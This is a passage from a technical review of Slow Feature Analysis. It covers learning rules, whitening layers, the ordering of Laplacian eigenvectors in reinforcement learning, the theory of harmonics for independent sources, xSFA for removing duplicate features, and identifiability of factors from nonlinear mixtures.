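These updates avoid storing a covariance matrix. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the matrix has 50,005,000 distinct entries, while each direction has only 10,000. The features can also adapt if the input changes, and the estimates from one episode can serve as the starting point for the next.

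Kompella and colleagues chose rules that converge to the individual eigenvectors, because some earlier incremental rules guarantee convergence only to the subspace those eigenvectors span. These rules converge only if the learning rate is small enough and the initial weights are not orthogonal to the true solution. The whitening directions converge in sequence, since the first must be roughly correct before the second can start to converge. Until the whitening has converged, orthogonal weight vectors can still give correlated outputs.

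In *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis*, Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues (2020) object that these rules are not local. In a local rule, the change to a connection depends only on quantities available in the two neurons it joins. Incremental SFA is not local because its update for the second feature uses all the weights of the first. Their alternative, Bio-SFA, keeps the outputs distinct by adding lateral connections between the output neurons. The neurons influence one another through these connections until their activity settles, and the strength of each connection follows the average product of the two neurons' recent outputs.

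The derivation of Bio-SFA starts from the sum of two successive values of each output, *y*(*t*) + *y*(*t* − 1). If the output has unit variance, the variance of this sum is 4 − Δ, so a slower output gives a larger variance. Bio-SFA maximises the total of these variances over all outputs, which is the same as minimising the sum of their Δ-values. Bio-SFA therefore has the rotation problem described above and guarantees only the subspace.

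The experiments don't resolve this, because Windolf and colleagues measured how far the total slowness of the outputs was from the best possible total, and rotating the outputs doesn't change that total. In their test on natural images, a small gap therefore shows that the 49 outputs spanned nearly the right subspace, but not that any one of them matched an SFA feature. A network with a single output doesn't have this ambiguity, and over a run of 50 million steps its output came to follow the hidden parameter of an erratic series like Hlynsson's.

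Bio-SFA learns the information needed to sort its outputs. Once the network has converged, its lateral weight matrix has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the outputs' changes, so one could compute the missing rotation from those weights.

### Training deep networks

PowerSFA, the method in *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, places a whitening layer at the end of a neural network. The layer computes the covariance matrix of the network's outputs over a batch of samples and repeatedly multiplies a random vector by it, which turns the vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It then subtracts that component from the matrix, a step called deflation, and repeats the process for the next one. The layer uses these components to whiten the outputs. Each operation is differentiable, so training can adjust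 the whole network to make the whitened outputs slower.

One experiment shows the effect of each constraint. A linear model had to produce six outputs from 500 noisy mixtures of cosine waves. Without constraints, all six outputs became nearly constant. With only the unit-variance constraint, the model extracted the slowest signals several times. With the whitening layer, the six outputs were uncorrelated and about as slow as those of standard SFA.

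Training the whole network together can also produce slower features than solving SFA layer by layer. In a test on distorted signals, a network with three second-degree expansions had an average Δ-value of 0.00153 with layer-by-layer SFA and 0.00034 after gradient training. A conventional network went from 0.184 to 0.0009. Gradient training started from the layer-by-layer solution, so these results don't show how well it would do from a random start.

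PowerSFA's features are unordered, but rotating them after training sorts them without changing their total slowness. A more serious limitation is that the layer decorrelates the features only within each batch. A batch needs at least as many samples as outputs, and many more for a good estimate of the covariances. If it consists of consecutive frames, it may contain almost no variation in the slowest features. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, make a similar criticism of another network layer that makes its outputs orthonormal batch by batch. They add that such layers can be numerically unstable, and report frequent crashes in their preliminary tests.

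A simpler approach is to leave the outputs unconstrained and add penalties to the loss. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a loss of this kind with three terms:

- the mean squared change, summed over the outputs
- the squared difference between each output's variance and 1, averaged over the outputs
- the squared covariance, averaged over pairs of different outputs

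This loss doesn't rank the outputs, so it can't determine the coordinates. It doesn't guarantee decorrelation either, as the two-source example shows. If each output follows one source, an output with variance *v* adds λ*v* + ½(*v* − 1)² to the loss, where λ is the Δ-value of its source. This is lowest at *v* = 1 − λ, so the best variances are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. Rotating the two outputs by 45 degrees leaves the loss unchanged but gives each output a variance of 0.5, with a covariance of 0.4 and therefore a correlation of 0.8.

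Stronger penalties reduce the problem. If both are 100 times larger, the highest correlation that any rotation can produce at the minimum is about 0.004. With three or more outputs, however, the averaging favors mixing. There are more pairs of outputs than outputs, so an error in one covariance adds less to the loss than an equal error in one variance. Rotations that replace errors in the variances with errors in the covariances therefore lower the loss.

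### Ordered coordinates in reinforcement learning

The most thorough work on the rotation problem comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers look for functions of the agent's state, such as its position in a maze, that change slowly as it moves. The functions they want are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the probabilities of moving between states. Wu and colleagues learned them with a neural network by minimising half the sum of the Δ-values over observed moves, plus a penalty for departing from unit variance and zero correlation. They note that minimising the sum determines only the subspace that the functions span, which is also all they evaluated.

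Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) added the weights in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*. With ten functions, the first has weight 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. They prove that if the eigenvalues are all different and the functions already lie in the right subspace, any strictly decreasing positive weights make the ordered eigenvectors the only minimum, up to sign. In the proof, they write the excess loss as a sum of terms, each containing the difference between two neighbouring eigenvalues. The simplest case of this sum is 0.8 sin² θ in the two-source example.

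Wang and colleagues scored each loss by the absolute cosine similarity between each of the ten learned functions and the corresponding true eigenvector, averaged over all ten. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Across six combinations of environment and input, the unweighted loss scored between 0.22 and 0.31 and the weighted loss between 0.78 and 0.99. The exact weights mattered little. Two other decreasing sequences of weights scored 0.95 and 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the original.

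The low scores of the unweighted loss are what one would expect if the network had found the right subspace but an arbitrary set of coordinates within it. A random rotation of the ten true eigenvectors would score about 0.26 on average, close to what Wang and colleagues measured, so the network may still have learned something useful.

Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, found a weakness in the weighted loss. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the functions satisfy the constraints exactly, but neural network training replaces them with penalties. Gomez and colleagues prove that training with a fixed penalty never settles at a point that satisfies the constraints, whether or not the loss has weights. This is why the example above ended with variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The best penalty strength also differed between environments, and earlier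 work had tuned it by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which are unknown in real applications.

Their alternative builds the order of the functions into the training steps. When two functions overlap, the penalty changes only the later one and treats the earlier one as fixed. The first function learns as if it were alone, the second only has to avoid overlapping with the first, and so on. This gives the effect of deflation while all the functions train together. The method also attaches an adjustable multiplier to each constraint. A multiplier keeps changing as long as the functions violate its constraint, so the constraints can hold exactly without an infinitely strong penalty. At the end of training, the multipliers also give estimates of the eigenvalues.

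Gomez and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only stable outcome of this procedure if no eigenvalue repeats and the penalty is strong enough. They compared the procedure with the weighted loss in 12 grid environments, training each method from 60 random starting points to learn 11 functions. The table gives the average similarity to the true eigenvectors in five of the environments.

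| Environment | Weighted loss | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| GridMaze-17 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.801 | 0.991 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.762 | 0.992 |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.833 | 0.841 |

The new method scored significantly higher in nine of the 12 environments. The weighted loss used the same penalty strength in all of them, which Gomez and colleagues had chosen using only three. Its worst scores may therefore be due more to its sensitivity to that setting than to the weighting itself. Gomez and colleagues also shuffled the learned functions every 20,000 training steps, and training restored the correct order each time.

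When the network received images instead of coordinates, the new method recovered the eigenvectors in only six of the 12 environments, and in some runs the output collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues suspect that settings carried over from the earlier experiments caused this. The estimated eigenvalues were also less accurate than the eigenvectors. In GridMaze-7, for example, the smallest eigenvalue above zero was 0.183, but the average estimate was 0.133.

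*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses the method to learn a representation for planning, and *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) describes it as needing little tuning.

### When two features are almost equally slow

All these ways of fixing the coordinates depend on differences between Δ-values. The penalty for a wrong rotation in the weighted loss is proportional to the difference, and so is the force that corrects a wrong order in the procedure of Gomez and colleagues. When the Δ-values are equal, the choice of rotation is arbitrary.

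Nearly equal Δ-values cause almost as much trouble, because a finite recording gives only estimates. Suppose two sources have Δ-values of 0.10 and 0.11, and their changes have a chance covariance of 0.005 in the recording instead of zero. The difference covariance matrix has rows (0.10, 0.005) and (0.005, 0.11), and its eigenvectors lie 22.5 degrees away from the sources. The first feature is 0.92*s*₁ − 0.38*s*₂. Its measured Δ-value is 0.098, so it appears slower than either source. With Δ-values of 0.1 and 0.9, the same chance covariance would rotate the features by only 0.4 degrees. A longer recording shrinks the chance covariance, but separating the sources takes more data when their Δ-values are closer.

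The grid environments give unclear evidence on how much this matters in practice. Both methods scored about the same and well below 1 only in GridRoomSym-4, a symmetric environment with repeated eigenvalues. This is to be expected, since the "true" eigenvectors used for the comparison are an arbitrary choice when eigenvalues repeat. But GridRoom-1 also has repeated eigenvalues, and both methods scored 0.99 there. Gomez and colleagues don't explain the difference.

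Even without mixing, features with close Δ-values can swap ranks from one recording to the next, so rank does not reliably identify a feature. The subspace they span is more reliable than the individual coordinates. If two features have Δ-values of 0.10 and 0.11 and the next has a Δ-value of 0.9, the data determine the plane of the first two well, and it is safer to interpret them as a pair.

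## Why uncorrelated features can repeat the same factor, and how to remove the copies

SFA usually returns more slow features than there are factors behind them, even when the recording is long and no two Δ-values are close. For example, it can return both a position *s* and its square *s*², so someone who treats each feature as a separate factor would count the position twice.

Between 2007 and 2014, Wiskott's group worked out which features SFA returns when the factors are independent, and used that theory to design an algorithm that removes the copies. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) began the theory in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* to predict the output of a simulated rat's visual system. Sprekeler and Wiskott (2008) extended it to independent factors in *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis*, and Sprekeler and colleagues developed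 the algorithm.

### Why the mixing does not matter

The theory assumes that SFA can search every function of the input that is smooth enough to have a variance and a Δ-value. No program can search them all, but one that uses a large expansion comes close. Under this assumption, the features don't depend on how the sources combined to produce the input, as long as the mixing lost no information.

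Let the input be *x* = *F*(*s*), where *s* is the list of sources and *F* is an invertible mixing function. Any function *g* of the input equals *g*(*F*(*s*)), so it is also a function of the sources. Because *F* has an inverse, any function of the sources is also a function of the input. The two sets of possible outputs are therefore identical. SFA compares functions only by their outputs, so it finds the same features from the input as from the sources. Sprekeler and Wiskott give the example of a film of a single rotating object. Three angles describe the object's orientation, so an unrestricted SFA would produce the same features from the pixels as from the angles.

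A restricted search doesn't have this property. Linear SFA on *x* and *y* searches a different set of outputs than linear SFA on *x*³ and *y*, so the results generally differ. So in practice, the theory is a good guide only if the expansion is rich enough to undo the mixing.

The theory also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, in both their values and their rates of change. *Singular Sturm-Liouville Problems with Zero Potential (q=0) and Singular Slow Feature Analysis* (Richthofer and Wiskott, 2020) illustrates this with an agent's position in a room. If the agent visits all parts of a rectangular room equally, knowing its position along one wall doesn't help predict its position along the other. In a circular room of radius 1, an *x* coordinate close to 1 implies a *y* coordinate close to 0, so the two coordinates are dependent. The agent's direction and distance from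 the centre might serve instead, but the direction jumps from 360 degrees to 0 on each full circle, and the theory requires continuous sources.

### The harmonics of a single source

Consider a feature *y* = *g*(*s*) that depends on one source. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the slope *g*′(*s*) times the rate of change of the source, so its Δ-value is

Δ = ∫ *g*′(*s*)² *K*(*s*) *p*(*s*) d*s*

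Here *p*(*s*) is the probability density of the source, and *K*(*s*) is the mean squared speed of the source when its value is *s*. Minimising this integral under SFA's constraints leads to the differential equation

(*pKg*′)′ = −λ*pg*

with *pKg*′ = 0 at both ends of the source's range. The solutions are the harmonics of the source, and the λ of each harmonic is its Δ-value. Mathematicians have studied equations of this type, called Sturm–Liouville problems, since the nineteenth century. One of their results is that the *i*th harmonic crosses zero exactly *i* times.

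Sprekeler and Wiskott use this result to prove that the first harmonic is monotonic, meaning it only rises or only falls as the source increases. Suppose it crosses from negative to positive at the value ξ. Above ξ, *g* is positive, so the right-hand side of the equation is negative and *pKg*′ decreases until it reaches zero at the upper end of the range. It is therefore positive between ξ and that end, and since *p* and *K* are positive, so is the slope *g*′. The same reasoning shows that *g*′ is positive below ξ.

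A monotonic feature is as good as the source itself for most interpretation, because each output value corresponds to exactly one source value. Higher harmonics lack this property. Richthofer and Wiskott prove that each harmonic has exactly one more turning point than the one before it. The second harmonic therefore rises and then falls, or the reverse, so two different source values can give the same output.

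The equation has simple solutions in two cases. If a source is uniformly distributed between 0 and *L* and its mean squared speed *K* is the same everywhere, the harmonics are cosines:

*g*ᵢ(*s*) = √2 cos(*i*π*s*/*L*), with Δ = *K*(*i*π/*L*)²

If a source is Gaussian with unit variance and its statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, its harmonics are Hermite polynomials. The first three are *s*, (*s*² − 1)/√2 and (*s*³ − 3*s*)/√6, and the *i*th has a Δ-value of *iK*. (The 2008 paper has *i*/*K*, a misprint, because the first harmonic is the source itself, whose Δ-value is *K*.) SFA can therefore recover a Gaussian source exactly, apart from its sign and scale, but it recovers a uniform source only in a distorted form.

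For other distributions, the harmonics are irregular waves. Sprekeler and Wiskott show that the high harmonics have longer wavelengths around values where the source moves quickly, which keeps the output's frequency in time roughly constant.

The monotonicity proof assumes that the source stays within a finite range, but a Gaussian source is unbounded. Richthofer and Wiskott found conditions under which the main results still hold. When *K* is well behaved, the condition is that the relative steepness of the density, |*p*′|/*p*, grows without limit towards the extremes. For a Gaussian source it equals |*s*|, so the condition holds. For a source with exponential tails it approaches a constant, so the condition fails, and SFA may have no separate, ordered list of harmonics to find.

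The number of copies depends strongly on the source's distribution. The Δ-values of a uniform source's harmonics grow as 1, 4, 9 and 16, while those of a Gaussian source grow only as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose one source has a Δ-value 20 times that of another. Four harmonics of the slower source come before the faster source if the slower one is uniform, but 19 do if it is Gaussian, and the twentieth ties. In the Gaussian case, a person who examined only the first ten features would see only functions of the slower source.

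### Products of harmonics

When there are several sources, SFA also returns features that depend on more than one of them. Sprekeler and colleagues prove that, for independent sources, the optimal features are the harmonics of the individual sources and all their products, ordered by Δ-value. The Δ-value of a product is the sum of the Δ-values of its factors.

The sum follows from the product rule. Let *g* be a harmonic of one source and *h* a harmonic of another, both with unit variance. The rate of change of their product is ġ*h* + *g*ḣ, and squaring and averaging this gives

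⟨ġ²*h*²⟩ + 2⟨*g*ġ*h*ḣ⟩ + ⟨*g*²ḣ²⟩

Because the sources are independent, each average is the product of an average for *g* and an average for *h*. The first term becomes ⟨ġ²⟩⟨*h*²⟩, which equals Δ(*g*) because ⟨*h*²⟩ = 1, and the last becomes Δ(*h*). The middle term contains ⟨*g*ġ⟩, which is half the average rate of change of *g*². Over a long recording this is zero, since *g*² cannot keep rising or falling. The same step shows that any two different products are uncorrelated.

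The same structure appears in vibrating objects. Sprekeler and Wiskott point out that the equation for the slow features also describes standing waves on a membrane with free edges. Each slow feature corresponds to one of the membrane's patterns of vibration, in order from the lowest frequency, and its Δ-value is the square of that frequency. A rectangular membrane vibrates along its length, along its width, and in patterns that are products of the two.

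### A worked example with two uniform sources

Suppose a toy wanders over a rectangular tray 2.5 metres long and 1 metre wide while a camera watches from above. It spends equal time everywhere, and its mean squared speed is the same in both directions. The two sources are its position along the length, *s*₁, and across the width, *s*₂. The product of the *i*th harmonic of *s*₁ and the *j*th harmonic of *s*₂ has a Δ-value proportional to

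(*i*/2.5)² + *j*² = 0.16*i*² + *j*²

where *i* = 0 or *j* = 0 means that the feature doesn't depend on that source. The slowest six features are:

| Feature | What it is | *i*, *j* | Relative Δ-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First harmonic of the position along the length | 1, 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Second harmonic of the position along the length | 2, 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | First harmonic of the position across the width | 0, 1 | 1.00 |
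| 4 | Product of features 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 1.16 |
| 5 | Third harmonic of the position along the length | 3, 0 | 1.44 |
| 6 | Product of features 2 and 3 | 2, 1 | 1.64 |

Only features 1 and 3 add information. Feature 2, for example, is a function of feature 1. With *c* = cos(π*s*₁/2.5), feature 1 is *g*₁ = √2*c*. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, feature 2 is

*g*₂ = √2(2*c*² − 1) = √2(*g*₁² − 1)

At the two ends of the tray, *g*₁ is 1.41 and −1.41, and *g*₂ is 1.41 at both. In the middle, *g*₁ is 0 and *g*₂ is −1.41. Feature 2 therefore shows how far the toy is from the middle, which *g*₁ already determines, and a plot of one feature against the other is a parabola. As with *s* and *s*² earlier, the two are still uncorrelated because *g*₁ is distributed symmetrically about zero.

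Feature 5 equals 2*g*₁³ − 3*g*₁, so it is also a function of feature 1. Richthofer and Wiskott (2018) note in *Global Navigation Using Predictable and Slow Feature Analysis in Multiroom Environments* that, in general, the higher harmonics of a uniform source are Chebyshev polynomials of the first harmonic, apart from scaling. Features 4 and 6 are products of features 1, 2 and 3, so they also contain nothing new.

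Someone who didn't know about the tray could easily mistake feature 2 for a second factor, because it has a natural name ("near an end"), a low Δ-value and no correlation with feature 1. Feature 4 comes only from the way SFA fills its list, but it might suggest an interaction in the toy's behaviour because it is high in two opposite corners and low in the other two.

Even the useful features are distorted. Moving the toy 25 centimetres starting at one end of the tray changes feature 1 by 0.07, while the same movement starting in the middle changes it by 0.44. The feature keeps positions in the correct order but exaggerates distances near the middle.

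Richthofer and Wiskott simulated an agent taking random steps of up to half a unit along a line 100 units long. They gave SFA the agent's position and the powers of that position up to the sixth. After 500,000 steps, the first four features were close to the cosine harmonics that the theory predicts. After 30,000 steps, the match was worse, especially for the higher harmonics, because the agent had not yet visited the line evenly. The first harmonic remained mostly monotonic even when its shape was wrong, so it is the safest one to interpret.

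### A first attempt to remove the copies

Blind source separation means recovering sources from a mixture without knowing the sources or how they were mixed. When the mixing is linear, looking for statistically independent outputs is usually enough. It isn't enough for nonlinear mixtures, because any distorted version of one source, *s*₁, is as independent of another source, *s*₂, as *s*₁ itself is. Blaschke, Zito and Wiskott (2007), in *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, proposed using slowness to choose among the distorted versions, since distortion usually makes a signal vary faster.

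Independent SFA rewards each output for correlating strongly with its own next value, which makes the output slow. It also penalises correlations between different outputs at 50 time delays of up to one second. This penalty is meant to make the outputs independent, on the reasoning that two related signals might be uncorrelated at the same moment but not at every delay.

Blaschke and colleagues tested it on pairs of music recordings. They combined two sound signals, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1, into

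*x*₁ = (*s*₂ + 3*s*₁ + 6) cos(1.5π*s*₁)
*x*₂ = (*s*₂ + 3*s*₁ + 6) sin(1.5π*s*₁)

The first sound moves the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) along a spiral of one and a half turns in the plane, and the second moves it slightly inwards or outwards. Separating the sounds means unrolling the spiral. Blaschke and colleagues expanded the two inputs into polynomials of up to fifth degree and counted a source as recovered if its correlation with an output exceeded 0.9.

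The method recovered both sources in 122 of 171 pairs, or 71%. A regression with access to the true sources succeeded in every pair, so the expansion was rich enough to undo the mixing. The 71% somewhat overstates how well the method works on its own, because Blaschke and colleagues used the true sources to adjust the balance between slowness and independence by hand for each pair.

In 20 of the 49 failures, the outputs scored better than the true sources on both slowness and the independence measure, so a better search would not have helped. When Blaschke and colleagues plotted one output against the other, they often found that one was largely a function of the other. They attribute this to the same symmetry that makes features 1 and 2 uncorrelated in the tray example. For a symmetrically distributed source, *s*₁ at one time can be uncorrelated with *s*₁² at every other time as well. If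 *s*₁² is also slower than *s*₂, the method selects this copy instead of the second source. Adding more delays doesn't solve the problem, because correlation at any delay measures only linear association.

Blaschke and colleagues detected the failures with a more sensitive test of dependence, which averages products of three and four output values and so responds to nonlinear relationships. For the fifth-degree results, the test separated successes from failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It doesn't require knowing the true sources, so it could also be used to check ordinary slow features.

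### Extended slow feature analysis

Extended SFA (xSFA), the algorithm of Sprekeler and colleagues, removes the copies explicitly instead of penalising them. The slowest feature is always the first harmonic of the slowest source. Once xSFA has this feature, it can calculate the other functions of that source and subtract them from the data, leaving the next source as the slowest remaining signal. The steps are:

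1. Expand the mixture into polynomials.
2. Run linear SFA on the result and keep only the slowest feature, as an estimate of one source.
3. Expand all the estimates found so far into polynomials, including products of different estimates, and whiten these functions.
4. From each coordinate of the expanded mixture, subtract the part that correlates with any of these functions. Then discard directions that have almost no variance left.
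5. Return to step 2 with what remains, and stop after finding the desired number of sources.

The deflation procedure described earlier subtracts only the feature itself, so it removes *s* but leaves *s*². Here, step 4 also removes *s*², *s*³ and so on, up to the chosen degree. If the other sources are independent of *s*, the subtraction doesn't damage them, because they are uncorrelated with every function of *s*.

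In the tray example, the first pass finds feature 1. Step 4 then removes features 1, 2 and 5 and the higher harmonics of the position along the length. The second pass finds the slowest remaining signal, feature 3, which is the position across the width. Features 4 and 6 are still in the data because a product of two sources is uncorrelated with any function of just one of them. If the example also had a third, faster factor, such as a flickering light, the next round of step 4 would remove these products before xSFA extracted that factor.

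### Tests on mixed sounds and artificial signals

Sprekeler and colleagues tested xSFA on the same spiral mixture, using excerpts from 14 string quartets by Bartók and 20 pieces of popular music in various genres. The two sounds play different roles in the mixture, so each pair gives two mixtures, making 182 from the quartets and 380 from the popular music. They expanded each mixture to seventh degree, which gives 35 coordinates, and removed 20 powers of the first estimated source.

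With enough training data, xSFA recovered both sources with correlations above 0.9 in more than 90% of cases. For the quartets, half a second of sound gave median correlations above 0.99 for the first source and 0.95 for the second. The popular music required at least two seconds for similar results. With longer quartet excerpts, xSFA tended either to work very well or to fail completely, which Sprekeler and colleagues attribute to the similar long-term statistics of the pieces.

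| Method | Test on the spiral mixture | Both sources above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent SFA | 171 pairs, 48 seconds of sound each, balance tuned by hand | 71% |
| Kernel TDSEP | String quartets, 0.9 seconds | 20% |
| xSFA | 182 and 380 mixtures, up to 5 and 10 seconds | Over 90% |

xSFA can be compared with independent SFA only indirectly, because the two methods were tested on different sets of mixtures. Kernel TDSEP, an earlier method that also uses correlations over time, was given the same quartets and training data as xSFA. In the few failures that Sprekeler and colleagues examined, kernel TDSEP had extracted the true sources but then selected the wrong signals from its output. The theory of harmonics gives xSFA a rule for choosing among the many candidate signals.

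The tests also support the prediction that the mixing doesn't matter. With unchanged settings, the results were about the same for several other nonlinear mixtures, for linear mixtures and for no mixing at all.

A harder test used six artificial sources made of filtered noise, with roughly evenly spaced Δ-values. Sprekeler and colleagues mixed them by applying a random rotation and a distorting function, twice. With 100,000 samples, xSFA recovered four of the six sources with correlations above 0.9. A linear regression with access to the true sources reached correlations of about 0.9, so those four estimates were better than any linear method could achieve. Accuracy fell steadily from the slowest source to the fastest.

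xSFA failed on a problem of separating two mixed images that an earlier method, MISEP, had solved. Sprekeler and colleagues suspect that broad patterns of light and dark made the images correlated with each other. If two sources overlap in this way, subtracting every function of the first also removes part of the second. Conversely, MISEP failed on the spiral because it settled on outputs that were independent of each other but still mixtures of the sources.

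### How errors accumulate

Each pass of xSFA relies on the estimates from earlier passes, so errors carry forward. Suppose the first estimate is 0.99*s*₁ + 0.14*s*₂ instead of *s*₁. Subtracting the part of *s*₂ that correlates with this estimate leaves 0.98*s*₂ − 0.14*s*₁, which contains some of the first source. Powers and products of the faulty estimate add further errors. In the six-source test, xSFA had to remove 125 functions of the first five estimates before looking for the sixth source.

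The choice of expansion affects the first estimate most. If the polynomials cannot undo the mixing, this estimate contains other sources, which makes every later step less accurate. But raising the degree too far also causes errors, because a few extreme samples dominate high powers. For a Gaussian signal of limited length, *s*²⁰ and *s*²² are almost perfectly correlated, which makes the covariance matrix nearly singular. Sprekeler and colleagues found that xSFA works with a fairly wide range of intermediate degrees.

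### How much data close Δ-values require

As the previous section showed, SFA may mix two signals when a recording is too short to tell their Δ-values apart. Sprekeler and colleagues derive a rule for the smallest relative difference that a recording can resolve:

δ/Δ ≈ 1/√*N*, with *N* = *T*/τ

Here δ is the difference between the two Δ-values, *T* is the length of the recording, and τ is the time over which the signals stay correlated with themselves, roughly 1/√Δ, so *N* is the number of approximately independent stretches in the recording. Halving the difference between two Δ-values quadruples the data required.

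Slow signals require long recordings because each independent stretch takes so long. Suppose the toy's position across the tray stays correlated with itself for about ten seconds. Features 3 and 4 differ in Δ-value by 16%, so separating them takes about 40 stretches, or six and a half minutes. If the difference were 2%, it would take 2,500 stretches, or about seven hours. Filming at a higher frame rate would produce more samples but no more independent stretches.

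For the string quartets, the rule gives only the rough scale. Their Δ-values were about 0.01, so the signals stayed correlated for about ten samples, and the most similar ones differed by about 5%. This implies 400 stretches, or 4,000 samples, which is less than a tenth of a second of sound. Good results took about half a second, around five times as much. Sprekeler and colleagues also caution that the rule may not apply to signals whose statistics change over time, such as music.

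Sources with very different Δ-values can be hard to separate too. In the popular music, one source was often 20 or more times slower than the other. If their Δ-values are 1 and 20, the product of their first harmonics has a Δ-value of 21, only 5% above that of the faster source. xSFA must also remove many harmonics of the slower source before it reaches the faster one. Sprekeler and colleagues suggest that this may be why the popular music needed more training data.

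The Δ-values also get closer together further down the list. For *S* Gaussian sources, the typical gap between neighbouring Δ-values shrinks in proportion to 1/Δ^(*S*−1). With six sources, features at twice the Δ-value are 32 times closer together. We can therefore expect only the slowest SFA features to match the theory, while later ones tend to be mixtures of several predicted features.

An intermediate sampling rate works best when memory or computing time limits the number of samples. If samples are too far apart, each value is nearly unrelated to the next, and every signal looks like noise with the same Δ-value. If they are too close together, neighbouring samples are almost identical, so a fixed number of them covers only a short recording with few independent stretches.

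On a square tray, the toy's positions along the two sides would be equally slow, and SFA might mix them no matter how long the recording was. Wiskott (2003), in *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis*, suggests treating such mixtures with independent component analysis, which looks for independent outputs. This can work if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

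### Later uses

Later work has used the theory more than it has tested xSFA on new kinds of data. Seabrook and Wiskott restate the factorisation into harmonics in their 2024 analysis of SFA. Müller and Schönfeld (2018), in *An extension to Slow Feature Analysis (xSFA)*, applied the method to the spiral mixture again, using 15 seconds of an air-raid siren and house music. The recovered waveforms closely resembled the originals, although they give no numerical score. They also note that the samples can be in any meaningful order, not only order of time. If the samples are ordered by position along a path, for example, a slow feature is one that changes little from place to place.

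Richthofer and Wiskott used xSFA to guide a simulated agent to a goal. An agent that can see only the effect of its next step may get stuck if its distance measure has several local minima. A monotonic feature avoids this because the difference between its current value and its value at the goal has a single minimum. So the agent first matches the slowest source to its value at the goal, then the next slowest, and so on. The sources did not have to be independent quantities in the world. In a room with visual features on opposite walls, approaching one wall means moving away from the other, and the theory suggests that SFA would find the agent's position between the walls.

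Two problems from the theory reappeared in this work. Sources that were almost equally slow became mixed, so widely separated places could have the same feature value. Finding several sources also required running SFA separately for each one, and generating and removing their nonlinear functions.

Richthofer and Wiskott therefore proposed a version that needs less computation, which runs ordinary SFA once and keeps all the copies. Once the agent has matched the first harmonic of a source to its value at the goal, all the other harmonics of that source match too, so the copies require no further movement. The agent can work through the slow features in order without knowing which ones are copies, but a person trying to name the features needs to know.

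## When temporal structure is enough to recover the true factors

xSFA can recover sources from a nonlinear mixture, but only if they meet its assumptions of independence and different speeds. Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, because a recording can fit several sets of factors equally well. A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine the true factors, up to trivial changes such as order and scale.

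Researchers differ on which changes to the true factors count as trivial. *TRACE* (2026) allows the factors to be reordered and each one to be transformed by its own increasing or decreasing function, which is roughly what SFA's first harmonics achieve. Other results recover the factors up to order and sign, or only up to a rotation. A rotation matters a great deal for interpretation because every coordinate may then mix all the factors.

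### Why independence at each instant is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate linear mixtures by looking for outputs that are independent at each instant, provided at most one source is Gaussian. Forré (2026) explains the reason for this condition in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the cloud's shape gives no information about the original axes.

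With nonlinear mixtures, the same problem affects almost every continuous distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen gave the standard counterexample in 1999, and *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) describes its construction. It stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. For example, if two independent sources are uniform between 0 and 1, stretching moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), a 45-degree rotation moves it to (0.91, 0.91), and undoing the stretch gives (0.82, 0.82). Doing this to every point gives new coordinates that each depend on both sources. These coordinates are again independent and uniform, so no test of independence at single instants can tell them from the originals.

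Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* that most methods for learning disentangled representations treated images as unrelated samples, even though Hyvärinen and Pajunen, and later Locatello and colleagues, had proved that such data do not determine the factors. Locatello and colleagues also found that the methods performed about equally well in controlled tests.

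Manring and Huang prove that the factors are also identifiable without temporal structure if the mixing is very smooth (real analytic) and the density of each source has a kink, like the sharp peak of a Laplace distribution. The stretching step in the counterexample would then need a kink too, which the smoothness assumption rules out. But a neural network can closely approximate a kink over a bounded range, so Manring and Huang warn that some sources identifiable in theory are not identifiable in practice.

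Temporal methods use evidence from how signals change over time. The rotated coordinates have the same distribution as the true sources at each instant, but they usually change differently from one instant to the next.

### Linear SFA as a form of independent component analysis

Suppose one signal is pure noise and another is a copy of it delayed by one step. The two are independent at any single instant but perfectly correlated at a delay of one step. Second-order ICA detects such relationships by requiring the correlation between different outputs to be zero at every time delay, not just at delay zero.

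In *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) proved that ICA based on time-delayed correlations is equivalent to linear SFA when the only delay is one step. Both methods begin by whitening the input, so only a rotation remains to be found. Let *C* be the matrix of correlations between the whitened signals at one moment and at the next, averaged over both directions of time. ICA finds the rotation that makes all the off-diagonal entries of *C* zero. SFA finds the outputs with the lowest Δ-values. An output's Δ-value is 2 minus twice its correlation with its own next value, so these outputs are the projections onto the eigenvectors of *C* with the largest eigenvalues. Rotating to the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix makes its off-diagonal entries zero, so both methods find the same outputs, which SFA also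 sorts by slowness.

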